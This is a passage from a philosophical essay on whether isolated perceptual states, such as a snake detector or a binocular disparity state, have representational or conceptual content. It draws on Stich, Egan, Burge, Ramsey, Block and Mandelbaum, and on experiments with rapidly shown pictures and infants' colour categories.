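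However, a low average loss doesn't show that a state represents anything. A mechanism that made the walker flinch at everything would have an average loss of 0.99 per encounter, less than half of B's, but it would carry no information about snakes because it would respond in the same way whether or not there was one. A does carry information about snakes. When it fires, the chance of a snake rises from 1% to about 5%, and when it doesn't fire, a snake is very unlikely.

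### "Snake", "possible snake" or "flinch"

If A's firing means "snake", it is wrong about 95% of the time. The calculator example suggests that we should reject an interpretation that makes a system wrong so often, but there was no reason for a working calculator to get those sums wrong. A's errors can be explained, because missing a snake is much worse than flinching unnecessarily. On some teleosemantic theories, A's firing can mean "snake" for this reason. But this explains only why it is useful to flinch so often, not why the state that causes the flinch should mean "snake" rather than something more cautious.

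Perhaps the firing means "possible snake". If "possible" means only that nothing has ruled a snake out, this is true even when A is silent, since A occasionally misses a snake. A better version is "the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000". The firing is then accurate on this path, even when a garden hose causes it, and the step from the shape to the firing is a sensible probabilistic estimate. The state can still be wrong, because if the walker moves to an island without snakes, A will keep firing at hoses and sticks although the chance is now zero.

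This reading is doubtful because nothing in the detector seems to represent chances. It has no states for 2% or 30%, and it can't revise an estimate when the evidence changes. We calculated the figure of 1 in 1,000 from the costs, but any other figure between the chance when A is silent and the chance when A fires would fit the detector's behaviour equally well.

The firing could also be an instruction to flinch. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to ask whether the step that produces it preserves truth. On that reading, the flinch at the hose was needless, but no state misrepresented the hose. Animal alarm calls can be read in the same two ways. The model in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* assumes that an animal flees and calls at the same time, as a single decision. The costs and benefits determine when the animal should call, whether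 we take the call to mean "predator" or "flee".

If the firing had more effects, we might be able to choose between these readings. Suppose it also turned the walker's eyes towards the object and made her quicker to notice movement in the grass. "Flinch" would explain only one of these effects, whereas "snake" or "possible snake" would help to explain all three. As long as the detector can only make her flinch, its behaviour gives us little reason to prefer one reading, so isolation makes it harder to say what the content is. Isolation does not cause the false alarms, since A would still be wrong about 95% of the time on the "snake" reading even if every firing caused a belief.

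### Errors in human reasoning

The inferences people make with their concepts often fail to preserve truth too. Malmgren's list of widely accepted forms of good argument includes generalising from a sample and inferring the best explanation of the evidence. She notes that philosophers have no agreed principle for deciding what belongs on the list. The walker learned most of what she knows about snakes through reasoning of this kind. If only truth-preserving steps could support a concept's content, very little of her reasoning about snakes would do so.

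People also reason badly. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, participants read about Linda, a politically active former philosophy student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the participants still had the concepts BANK TELLER and AND. If they hadn't, they wouldn't have been judging a conjunction, and we would have to describe their mistake differently.

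Ludwig and Munroe require any account of inference to allow for mistakes of this sort, and they say that someone who commits the base-rate fallacy, which is to ignore how common something is, still makes an inference. Suppose we tell the walker that detector A catches 99% of snakes and has just fired. She might conclude that there is almost certainly a snake, although the chance is only about 5%. She needed the concept SNAKE to make this mistake about snakes.

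A defender of step 3 can reply that a person's mistakes occur among many sound inferences, and that the walker can come to understand her error if somebody shows her the figures. The detector makes only one kind of step, and on the "snake" reading that step usually goes wrong. This reply is fair, because a person can keep a concept despite a few bad inferences, but it doesn't follow that a state could have the same content if it never took part in a good one.

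But the reply depends on the detector having few links, which was already the point of step 2. If that is the problem, it would remain even if every firing were correct. Truth preservation matters more for a concept such as AND, whose characteristic inferences all preserve truth, than for SNAKE. A circuit that often went from "*p* # *q*" to false conclusions would be a poor candidate for representing conjunction.

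### What makes a step an inference

Someone could give up the claim about truth and argue instead that modules don't make inferences at all, not even bad ones. Harman took the opposite view, that perception is inference all the way from the retina. In his 1973 book *Thought*, he noted that people judge distance from cues such as the way one surface overlaps another. These cues make it reasonable to think that an object is in a certain place, so it is natural to say that the perceiver infers its position. We already say that computers calculate and infer, and Harman thought we could say the same of a perceiver if we think of her as an information-processing device. He also argued that the inference can't start from how things look, because reasoning from the cues helps to determine how they look.

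Stich replies that the issue is whether the processes in perception are similar in fundamental ways to those by which beliefs lead to new beliefs, not whether the word "inference" sounds natural here. He treats this issue as an empirical one. In 1978, he thought neither kind of process was understood well enough to settle it, although computer models had made it plausible that the two were "essentially congruent".

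Michael Devitt distinguishes between rational-causal and brute-causal processes. In a rational-causal process, one state leads to another partly by providing a reason for it, as when a walker sees a shed skin and concludes that a snake has been there. In a brute-causal process, one state simply produces another, as when a loud bang makes someone jump. *Linguistics is not Psychology* describes the view he opposes, that speakers derive their judgements about grammar from internally represented rules by a process "both causal and rational". Ludlow (2009) explains in *Review of Ignorance of Language* that Devitt thinks the rules of a language describe what a speaker's skill produces. In his view, the speaker doesn't know the rules, and they don't govern the processing in her head.

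Even if Devitt is right that the parser doesn't represent rules, its steps might still be inferences. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that a thinker must be able to use some rules without representing them. If she had to represent modus ponens, the rule that takes her from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, she would need another rule to apply it, and so on without end. Some rules must therefore be part of how a mind works, and a parser could have rules of that kind too.

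Ludwig and Munroe set a stricter standard for inference. On their account, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes the premises to support it, though being disposed to treat the step as correct might be enough. She takes no such attitude to the steps by which a module works out depth, so for those steps to be inferences, a smaller agent inside her would have to take it. That agent would also need beliefs, and Ludwig and Munroe argue that we can make sense of beliefs only in something that also has preferences. A visual module has a function, as a heart does, but it has no preferences.

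They add that an agent applying Emmert's law would need the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication, and that having these concepts requires being able to use them in other areas, which the visual system can't do. This part of their case assumes that a system confined to one task has no concepts, and concludes that the system makes no inferences. It would therefore be circular to use it to show that isolated states lack conceptual content.

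Ludwig and Munroe also present a dilemma for explaining perception by inferences inside a module. We still need to explain how the module makes those inferences. If we appeal to further inferences at a lower level, the same problem arises. If we can explain the module's inferences without appealing to others, Ludwig and Munroe ask why we couldn't explain perception that way from the start. But both explanations may be useful. An engineer can explain a calculator entirely in terms of its circuits, but we still need arithmetic to explain why calculators with different circuits give the same answer.

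Ludwig and Munroe can accept much of this answer because they think it helps to describe a module as if it reasoned. They call a process "ratiomorphic" if its causal structure matches a system of representations and rules in a way that shows how the process produces useful perceptions. A process can match such a system even if none of its states represent anything.

If inference requires the thinker to take the premises as support, even some ordinary beliefs are hard to classify. In one of Malmgren's examples, Zinar hears Elif say "I'm hungry" in Kurmanji and comes to believe that she has said she is hungry. His belief is justified, but he can't say how he arrived at it. Malmgren argues that there is pressure both to count such beliefs as inferential and not to. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes a requirement stronger than a mere causal chain but weaker than a belief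 about the premises. He argues that when a person makes an inference, a feeling typically provides the sense that the conclusion follows. A module presumably has no such feeling, but Shea's proposal is about inference by persons, so it doesn't rule out a simpler kind of inference in modules.

Hilary Kornblith requires much less. In a passage that *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* quotes, he discusses the plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. If it learns from experience that a particular animal is harmless, it stops performing for that animal. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because representational states interact on the basis of their content. The snake detector lacks the flexibility that makes the plover a persuasive example, since it would keep making the walker flinch at the same hose every morning.

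In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Kornblith's definition is too broad, but they don't require inference to be conscious. They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then showed *p* for a twentieth of a second between two masking images, so that the participants weren't aware of it. This made *q* easier to process. Showing *q* the same way did not make *p* easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. A mere association between *p* and *q* would not explain the difference.

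On their account, a step is an inference if it goes from one sentence-like representation to another because a rule built into the system applies to their structure. Such rules, like modus ponens, apply whatever the subject matter. They contrast this with a system built to go from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" as a fixed routine. The routine follows a rule and need not be an association, but the rule is specific to rain and streets, so the step is not an inference. They say early perception contains steps that follow rules but are not inferences. A photograph of a banana also lacks the right structure for inference, because we can cut it anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene, whereas a sentence has definite parts.

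Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are mainly interested in steps between thoughts, but we can apply their definition to a module. The circuit for "and" meets the definition if the strings in its store are representations, because it joins and separates them by their form, whatever they are about. The snake detector doesn't meet it, because its step from a curved shape to "snake" is a fixed routine like the one about rain. That step would still be a fixed routine if its result were available to everything else in the walker's mind.

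## What it means to say that an isolated state represents something

The disparity state in Stich's example registers that a dot is displaced by five seconds of arc between the two retinas. The viewer can't report this state or reason from it, and she may never have heard of a second of arc. What does a scientist claim by saying that the state represents the displacement?

The scientist's claim that the state represents displacement should allow for the state to be wrong. Someone who stares at wallpaper with a repeating pattern may see it at the wrong depth, because her visual system has matched a flower in the left image with the neighbouring flower in the right. Dots could cause the same kind of mismatch, and the state would then occur even though the dot's real displacement was different. It is natural to say that the state is wrong in such a case. If it is, the scientist's claim is correct,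 because a state can be wrong about displacement only if it represents displacement.

### Resemblance to a belief

Stich offers what he calls a hint of how he would analyse talk of isolated states representing something. A state represents that *p* if it bears some interesting resemblance to the belief that *p*. It may resemble the belief in its ordinary causes, in some of its inferences, or in its other effects. The belief is the prototype, and other states can represent the same thing to a greater or lesser degree. Stich sets no minimum, and how much resemblance is enough depends on the needs of the inquiry.

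The disparity state and the belief that the dot is displaced are alike in at least two ways. A displaced dot normally causes the state, and a displaced dot could also lead a scientist with the right instruments to form the belief. The scientist might infer from her belief that the dot will look nearer than its neighbours, and the state leads the viewer to believe that it does look nearer.

On this account, isolation weakens an ascription of content without making it false. A state with fewer inferential links is less like a belief, but a psychologist who studies depth perception cares mostly about what the state responds to and how it affects what people see. Comparing the state to a belief would mislead her if she wanted to predict what people would say about their retinas.

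Without a minimum degree of resemblance, however, it is hard to exclude anything from counting as a representation. A doorbell's ring resembles the belief that somebody is at the door, since a visitor causes both and both lead someone to open the door. Stich could reply that no inquiry needs to describe the ring this way, but then whether it represents a visitor depends on what people happen to be investigating. The account also takes the content of beliefs for granted, so it can't explain how anything comes to represent in the first place.

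An ascription of content can be false even when we know its purpose. If the supposed disparity state turned out to respond to the brightness of the dots rather than their positions, it would lack the causes and effects that made it resemble a belief about displacement.

Harman counted every state from the retina onwards as a belief, so he faced a different problem, which was to say what a viewer believes when her retina is stimulated. She presumably doesn't believe that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because she knows little psychology. Harman answered that the stimulations are non-linguistic representations and are not about stimulation. He added that it might be impossible to put their content into words, even if we knew much more about the system.

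Stich thinks that Harman has misidentified the difficulty, which comes from calling the state a belief. We avoid saying "she believes that her retina is being stimulated in this way" because she has no access to any such belief and couldn't reason from it. The same would be true whatever sentence we used to state the belief. If we say only that the state represents something, we can describe what it represents with an ordinary sentence about the displaced dot.

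Stich's diagnosis is convincing, but it doesn't show that the sentence captures the content completely. The sentence gives an exact figure, while the state may only place the displacement within a range. "The hill is steep on its north side" can be a correct report of what a contour map shows, although the map shows much more. Harman may similarly be right that no sentence is equivalent to the state. But if he meant that no sentence could be even partly right, we couldn't test any claim about the state's content.

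### A mathematical function and a gloss

Another response is to leave content out of psychology, as Stich himself proposed in 1983. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation in classical computational theories*, explains that Stich wanted psychologists to classify internal states by their formal properties rather than by what they are about. In one of Stich's examples, Mary inhales smoke and runs out of a building. We would normally say she believed the building was on fire and wanted to leave if it was. Stich describes the same episode as a series of interactions between uninterpreted strings, such as "if F then L".

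Zenon Pylyshyn objected that we need content to explain how thinking can be rational. Ramsey replied that this depends on what "rational" means. If it means following the rules of logic, a system can do that by manipulating uninterpreted strings. If it means acting on beliefs and desires, Pylyshyn is assuming that psychology must include them. Neither sense justifies ascribing content to the disparity state, which nobody regards as the viewer's reason for anything.

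Noam Chomsky denies that we can meaningfully ask about the content of a person's internal representations when she sees a cube. For him, "representation of a noun phrase" is a convenient name for a structure with a certain role in processing, and the structure need not stand for anything. Frances Egan objects that this would count too many things as representations, since an intelligent system has many kinds of states between its inputs and outputs.

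Egan keeps content but divides it into two kinds. Her simplest example is a machine that adds. We assign numbers to its physical states so that entering the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to enter the state for *n* + *m*. The states for 2 and 3, for instance, must lead to the state for 5. These numbers are the states' mathematical content, and they stay the same whether the machine is adding sheep or pounds.

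Her other example is the filter that helps detect edges in Marr's theory of vision. It computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the array of light intensities in the image. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and the star means that the filter blurs the image by using these weights to average each point with its neighbours. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how the slope of the intensity changes from place to place.

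For example, suppose a row of intensities is 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, and continues in the same way at both ends. Blurring replaces each number with a quarter of its left neighbour plus half of itself plus a quarter of its right neighbour, which gives 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. Adding the two neighbours of each blurred number and subtracting twice the number itself then gives 0, 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, 0. The change of sign, called a zero-crossing, falls between the fourth and fifth places, exactly where dark meets light.

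This calculation doesn't depend on the numbers being about light. Egan points out that the same device could be used for hearing and still compute the same function. To explain how it helps an animal see, a theorist adds that its inputs represent light intensities and its outputs represent sudden changes in them. Egan calls this second kind of content cognitive content and regards it as a gloss on the theory. The theorist chooses it partly because it makes the explanation easy to follow.

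Egan illustrates how much choice there is in describing what a state represents by imagining a visual mechanism whose states, on Earth, vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows. Textbooks could use "edge" on Earth and "shadow" on the other planet, or a joint edition could use an invented word, "edgedow", that covers both. The computational theory would be the same in every edition, but readers on Earth would find the joint one harder to use.

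We can apply Egan's distinction to the disparity state by supposing that the visual system subtracts a dot's position in one image from its position in the other. If the result is 5, the state's mathematical content is just the number 5. In a model of reaching that Egan discusses, the brain uses subtraction to find how far the hand is from its target, and she notes that a sailor could use the same calculation to plot a course to buried treasure. We say that the disparity state represents a displacement between two retinal images because we want to explain how people see depth.

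When the system matches the wrong dots, it may still subtract correctly. On Egan's account, we call the result a misrepresentation because the system has failed at the task we set out to explain, which is seeing where things are. The mathematical content can also be wrong if a fault makes the system produce 6 instead of 5.

A claim about mathematical content is false if the physical states don't normally follow the function. The gloss is false if the visual system doesn't use the state in seeing depth, even if the state reliably accompanies the displacement. But if several glosses fit how the system uses the state, Egan thinks we choose between them for practical reasons.

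This seems to give the theorist too large a role, since animals saw depth long before anyone tried to explain it. Egan's computational theory also includes facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity often occur at object boundaries. On Shea's theory, such facts and the system's task together give a state its content. A realist could accept all the facts in Egan's theory and conclude that they already give states their content.

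Egan doubts that such facts determine a single content. A state that makes a frog snap out its tongue correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. She calls it "something of a fool's errand" to decide which of these the state really represents. Shea also accepts some indeterminacy, so he could treat "displacement" and "difference in depth" as rough descriptions of the same content. Their disagreement is partly about how exact an ascription of content must be to state a fact about the system.

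### Accuracy in perception

Tyler Burge thinks perception has content whether or not a theorist finds it useful to say so. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature have conditions for being correct or incorrect. In his view, we can't replace them with reliable causes, information processing or biological functions. His evidence comes from perceptual psychology, which he thinks cannot explain perception without states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

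The conditions for accurate perception do not depend on inferences between sentence-like thoughts. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Origins of Objectivity* describes these conditions as roughly "non-propositional analogs of truth-conditions". For example, an accurate perception of a dog must be caused by that dog. Burge denies that perceptual systems literally make inferences. If he is right, a perceptual state can have content without the inferential links that a belief has, although this doesn't make its content conceptual.

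But Burge's view may not support the claim that the disparity state represents the displacement. In *Perception*, Burge distinguishes perceiving from sensing, and perceptual representation from the kind that information theory describes. His test for perceptual representation is constancy, the ability to perceive a thing's size, shape or colour as the same when the stimulation of the senses changes. We see a friend as the same size when she walks away, though her image on the retina shrinks.

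Disparity alone does not give depth constancy. If a person's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, a disparity of five seconds of arc corresponds to a depth of about 0.4 millimetres at a distance of one metre, but about 1.5 millimetres at two metres. To see the same depth correctly at both distances, the visual system must combine disparity with information about distance. By Burge's test, the state that results from combining them is a perceptual representation of depth, while the disparity state probably only registers a relation between two images. If so, the scientist's claim is false in Burge's strict sense, although it may be true in the looser sense he thinks scientists often use.

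Some critics doubt that constancy separates representations from other states. They ask why a response that corrects for changes in the light should represent anything if a simple response to light does not. A camera with automatic white balance gives a white shirt much the same colour value in sunlight and lamplight, but few people would say that it perceives the shirt. Burge could answer that a camera lacks the rest of an animal's psychology, but he would then need more than constancy to explain the difference.

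### Whether the state works as a representation

Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) raises what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation should explain what it does in the system that makes it serve as one. Ramsey imagines a theorist who claims that representations cause most illnesses, but uses "representation" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory might explain the illnesses very well, but not because viruses and bacteria represent anything.

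Ramsey compares representations to a compass needle. Knowing that the needle's position depends on magnetic north, and whether the compass is in someone's hand or on a dashboard, doesn't explain how the needle serves as a representation. We also need to know that someone uses its position to find north. Similarly, we might know how a coin operates a vending machine and how it acquired its value, but not understand money if we didn't know that people exchange coins for goods.

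Scientists often use a less demanding notion, which Ramsey calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi (2018) reports in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey finds this notion behind claims about edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. Ramsey thinks a reliable cause is not enough to make a state a representation. If the disparity state only reacts to displaced dots and triggers the next stage, it doesn't meet his challenge.

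The disparity state may do more than this, because it belongs to a series of states for displacements of zero, five, ten seconds of arc and so on. The series would work like the scale on a ruler if later stages relied on this order, so that at a given distance the state for ten led to about twice as much apparent depth as the state for five. Artiga (2026) examines the view that structural representations differ from detectors because a system exploits a correspondence between their structure and the structure of something else. The snake detector can only fire or not fire, so it has very little structure to exploit.

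Morgan objects that plants also have structural representations, so having them is not distinctive of minds. The disparity state could still represent the displacement, provided that "represents" doesn't imply that the system has a mind of its own.

Ward (2026) proposes that a state that directs behaviour represents something only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. If the snake detector's firing is an instruction to flinch, it fails this condition because it has no other use.

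Ramsey judges whether a state is a representation by comparing what it does with our ordinary understanding of representation, which he admits requires a judgement call. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend scientists' broader use of the word. They think it would be premature to restrict the word to fit philosophers' expectations, since nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition. *Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion but restricts it to systems we regard as organisms. The disparity state would then count as a representation and the doorbell would not, but the Venus flytrap's detector might count too.

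Ramsey's best reply is that redefining "representation" doesn't make a state do what people expect a representation to do. For example, people expect a representation to explain some errors by being wrong about the world, and a state that merely responds to its causes can't do this. On his account, the scientist's claim is false if no process uses the disparity state to stand for the displacement, however closely the two correspond.

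### Objections from consciousness and from language

John Searle argues that computation cannot give a state content. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a box of Chinese characters and a rulebook in his own language. The man receives questions in Chinese and uses the rules to assemble sensible replies. The rules identify characters only by shape, so he never learns what they mean. Searle concludes that symbols in a computational process have at most the meaning that outsiders assign to them. If he is right, the number 5 is part of the scientist's description of the disparity state, not part of the state itself.

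A common reply is that the man's symbols need the right causal links to the world. The disparity state has such links, because displaced dots cause it. But Ramsey points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that computation by itself doesn't provide content. Searle thinks causal links don't provide it either. He connects content closely with consciousness, and viewers are not conscious of disparities, so he would reject the scientist's claim if she meant it literally.

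Terence Horgan and George Graham agree with Searle about the importance of consciousness but draw a more favourable conclusion. They suggest that the contents of conscious states could determine those of unconscious ones. We would hold the conscious contents fixed and look for the interpretation of all the other states that makes the whole system most rational. They are fairly optimistic that only one interpretation would succeed.

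Egan replies that scientists don't assign content in this way. Randy Gallistel, for example, concluded that a Tunisian desert ant represents its position by studying how the ant finds food and what errors it makes, without considering what the ant might experience.

Bennett and Hacker object to ascribing to a part what is true only of the whole, and their objection rests on what our words mean. They argue that we apply words such as "believe" and "see" to a creature because of how it behaves. They accept that brain activity can correlate with features of a scene. But in their view, a representation in the full sense is a symbol, and a symbol needs someone who uses it according to rules. The viewer doesn't use her disparity states this way, since she doesn't know she has them. If the scientist means more than a correlation, Bennett and Hacker would call her claim confused. If she means only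 a correlation, they can accept the claim, but then the state can't be inaccurate.

Martin Davies responds to objections of this kind by distinguishing several ways of being about something. Even if only a conscious person can have a thought about a displacement, a state in her visual system might be about it in another way. Davies calls the content of such a state nonconceptual.

This answer succeeds only if the state does more than carry information the way tree rings do. The wallpaper gives some reason to think it does. We explain why the paper looks too near or too far by saying that the visual system matched the wrong flowers and so registered a displacement that no flower in the pattern has. We could describe the same causes without calling this a mistake, but we would leave out how the result differs from the one that normally helps people see depth. Chomsky would reply that the word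 "mistake" reflects only our interests. That is a reason to doubt that physics needs the word, but the scientist was trying to explain how people see.

### What a listener may infer

Suppose the scientist tells a colleague, "This state represents that the dot is displaced by five seconds of arc." The colleague shouldn't infer, on any of these accounts, that the viewer could report the displacement or use it as a premise, or that the viewer believes what the sentence says. Even Harman, who calls the state a belief, doesn't think this sentence states what the viewer believes. The colleague can usually infer that a dot with that displacement would normally produce the state. What else she can infer depends on which account the scientist accepts.

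| Account | The listener may also infer | The listener may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stich | The state shares some important causes or effects with the belief that the dot is displaced | That it shares most of them |
| Harman | The state provides data for perceptual inference | That the sentence fully expresses its content |
| Egan | The system computes a particular function, and this description helps to explain how people see depth | That the state would have the same cognitive content in a different environment |
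| Burge, in the strict sense | The state can be accurate or inaccurate, and psychology needs this fact to explain perception | That the viewer has a concept of displacement |
| Ramsey | Some process uses the state to stand for the displacement | That the state resembles a belief |
| Searle | Someone finds it useful to interpret the state in this way | That the state has any content of its own |
| Bennett and Hacker | Nothing more than the correlation | That the state can be mistaken |
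| Davies | The state has nonconceptual content | That the state is about the displacement in the way a thought is |

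## Whether what a module delivers is already a concept

The disparity state stays inside the visual system, but the viewer can report that one dot looks nearer than another and reason from what she sees. If inferential links give a state its conceptual content, a module's outputs are better candidates for having such content than its intermediate states. How much better depends on what those outputs represent. When the walker looks at her dog, vision might represent only a brown shape of a certain size, which she then judges to be a dog, or it might produce a representation that already contains the concept DOG.

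### Shallow outputs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine features of modules from Fodor's book, one of which is that their outputs are "shallow", meaning that they go only a little beyond what the stimulus reveals. Vision might produce the information that there is a dog ahead, but not that the dog is overdue for its vaccinations. Fodor thinks the function of perception is to provide thought with a representation of the world that leaves out irrelevant variation, such as changes in the size of the dog's image on the retina.

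Fodor was less clear about how much a shallow output contains. Caplan points out in a commentary that Fodor sometimes makes modules responsible for perceptual beliefs, and elsewhere suggests outputs as primitive as Marr's "primal sketch", roughly a map of edges and lines. Caplan thinks Fodor meant something in between. For language, the output would be the syntactic structure of a sentence, and for vision it would be "basic categories" of objects.

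Even a module's output can be hard to reason with, as syntactic structure shows. An untrained speaker cannot use "the second word is a noun" as a premise, although other systems in her mind presumably use that information to interpret the sentence.

Basic categories are more promising, because people reason with them all the time. DOG is a basic-level concept, while ANIMAL is more general and LABRADOR more specific. Children learn words for basic categories first, and adults apply them fastest. Mandelbaum (2024), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, adds that they are the most abstract categories we can recognise by shape. Most birds have roughly the same shape, which differs from that of a fish. A visual system that works out shapes might therefore reach the category BIRD without using anything the viewer knows about how birds live.

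### Pictures shown for 13 milliseconds

Mandelbaum believes that vision does deliver basic-level concepts, and some of his evidence comes from an experiment by Molly Potter and her colleagues (2014). Block (2023) describes it in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Participants saw six or twelve pictures in rapid succession, each for 13 to 80 milliseconds. Just before or just after the series, they read a short description such as "swan", "campfire" or "bear catching fish", and said whether any of the pictures had matched it. If they said yes, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen.

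At the fastest rate, all twelve pictures went by in 156 milliseconds. Participants still did better than chance, even when they read the description only afterwards. They did almost as well with twelve pictures as with six, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the time each picture was shown.

A person needs concepts to match a picture to the words "bear catching fish". Mandelbaum argued that 13 milliseconds was too short for a later system to apply concepts to what vision had produced, so vision itself must have applied them. Potter and her colleagues had drawn a different conclusion, that the brain can recognise a picture without signals returning from higher areas to lower ones.

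Block objects that the brain can keep processing a picture after it leaves the screen. Each new picture acts as a mask, which interferes with the processing of the one before but doesn't necessarily stop it. Potter's group compared this to a car wash, where one car can be drying while another is being washed. The description came 200 milliseconds after the last picture, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so they could have applied the concepts during that time.

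To test the masks, John Maguire and Piers Howe masked the pictures with coloured lines. Participants failed at 13 and 27 milliseconds and succeeded at 53. Early vision processes lines and edges, so a mask made of lines should interfere most with a picture still at that stage. If so, the pictures were still in early vision when the mask took effect, well after they had left the screen.

Mandelbaum replies that two of the four kinds of mask in that study, landscapes and visual noise, left the 13-millisecond result intact. Howe later found that people could categorise natural scenes at 31 milliseconds even with the coloured lines. These results make Potter's finding look more reliable, but they concern the shortest exposure from which people can recognise a picture. Block's objection would apply whatever its length.

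Mandelbaum accepts that exposure times aren't his best evidence, and turns to studies that time the whole response. In one, people moved their eyes towards a face about 100 milliseconds after it appeared, and they tended to look at the face even when their task was to find a vehicle. Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher found that as soon as people could tell that a picture contained an object, they could name its basic category. Naming a narrower category, such as "rose" rather than "flower", took longer and produced more errors.

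Block suspects that this last result is partly true by definition, since psychologists identify the basic level partly by how quickly people use it. Mandelbaum answers that they also identify it by its middle position in a hierarchy, its short names and how early people learn it. None of these entails that people recognise basic-level categories as soon as they see anything. He seems to be right, but a rapid judgement that follows or overlaps with perception could produce the same timing.

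Block explains the fast eye movements differently. Bria Long, Talia Konkle and their colleagues distorted pictures of animals and artefacts until people could no longer say what the pictures showed. The distorted pictures still carried information about whether the original showed an animal or an artefact, and whether the real thing was large or small. Curvature is one clue, because animals tend to have more curves than artefacts. A person could therefore look quickly towards an animal without recognising it as a dog or a bear.

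This explanation weakens step 2 of the argument. Block takes Long's results to show that thought has some access to the middle stages of vision, before the visual system has recognised any object. If so, at least some intermediate states are less isolated than Fodor supposed. It doesn't follow that people can use them freely as premises. A viewer who has a hunch that a blurred shape is an animal still can't reason from its degree of curvature unless she notices the curves.

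### Whether a snake module needs the concept SNAKE

Mandelbaum has another argument, which doesn't depend on the timing experiments. Adults and young children find snakes and spiders in a display faster than they find other things. Suppose a module is responsible. He argues that it would be of little use if it registered only a snake-like shape, because the animal needs to know that there is a snake. It may be worth mistaking a garden hose for a snake, but he sees no such benefit in registering that the hose is snake-shaped. He concludes that the module must output the concept SNAKE.

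The walker's detector helps to show where this goes wrong. It protects her by making her flinch, and it would do so just as well if she had never acquired the concept of a snake. A module that supported more flexible behaviour, such as calling the dog or warning other people, would have to affect her beliefs. But it could do this by causing the belief that there is a snake, just as the sound of a fire alarm, which is not a concept, can make someone believe that there is a fire.

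His argument works better as an argument about content. If the module evolved because it helped animals avoid snakes, that is a reason to say, as Millikan would, that its output represents snakes and not just long, thin shapes. Block could accept this, because he holds a version of the state view, on which a perception and a thought can share a content. For him, a concept is an element of a representation that has a role in thinking, reasoning, deciding and the like. A perceptual representation of a snake could therefore be accurate under the same conditions as the thought that there is a snake, without being a concept.

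Part of Block's evidence that perception lacks concepts is that we can think some things that we can't perceive. A person can think that a leaf is brown or green, or that a tree is not a pine, but she can't see the leaf as brown-or-green or the tree as not-a-pine. If perceptual states contained the concepts BROWN and GREEN, we would expect them to combine with OR and NOT as they do in thought.

Mandelbaum regards this as Block's strongest argument and offers two replies. The first is that we don't see probabilities either, yet the visual system may use them, so it might also use "or" at a stage we don't experience. The second is that vision might have its own internal language, with subjects and predicates but no logical vocabulary. On the second reply, vision would have reusable components that can take part in only some of the inferences open to thought. Whether these components are concepts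 would depend on how many of those inferences a concept must be able to take part in, and experiments on vision could not settle that.

### Colours before colour concepts

Block's main example of a perceptual category that isn't a concept comes from infants. Alice Skelton, Anna Franklin and their colleagues (2017) studied babies between four and six months old. They showed each baby one colour repeatedly until she lost interest, then showed it beside a new one. If she looked longer at the new colour, she was treating the two as different. The babies' responses fell into five categories, roughly reddish, yellowish (from orange-brown to yellow-green), greenish, bluish and purplish. Four of the five boundaries between these categories match common boundaries in the world's colour vocabularies. Babies can often tell apart two shades within one category when they see them side by side, so the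 categories don't simply reflect the limits of their eyesight.

Teresa Wilcox (1999) tested whether infants use these categories to form expectations. She moved an object behind a screen just wide enough to hide it, and on some trials a different object came out the other side. At four and a half months, infants looked longer when a ball went in and a box came out, which suggests that the change surprised them. By seven and a half months, they also looked longer when a truck replaced a duck. They did not look longer when a green ball replaced a red one until eleven and a half months.

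Wilcox's screen hid the object so briefly that the infants may not have needed to keep it in mind. Patrice Tremoulet and her colleagues (2000) therefore provide a better test of reasoning. A disc came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a triangle did the same. The triangle's trip lasted about four seconds, and infants had to remember the disc throughout to expect it when the screen went up. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if an object had changed shape but not if it had changed colour.

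So infants of this age seem to have representations of colour categories that affect what they look at but not what they expect. These representations aren't hidden inside early vision. Block thinks the infants are probably conscious of the colours, since they get bored with an old one and turn to a new one. If he is right, a module can deliver a category to the rest of the mind without delivering a concept.

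Another possible explanation is that infants can reason about colour but don't think it matters. A change in lighting might make the same ball look green, but it couldn't make a duck look like a truck. Wilcox and her colleagues later showed infants a red cup pouring salt and a green cup hammering a peg. After two rounds of such demonstrations, infants of nine and a half months began to look longer when the red ball became green. Those of seven and a half months needed three rounds.

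Block interprets this as evidence that infants don't normally notice colour, in the sense of classifying it in thought, until they see that it goes with a function. He allows that they might have colour concepts without activating them, which limits what the experiments show about isolation. A few minutes of demonstration changed what these infants could do with colour, so their case falls somewhere between that of the friend who tried to check email in a power cut and that of a speaker who can't reason from her grammar.

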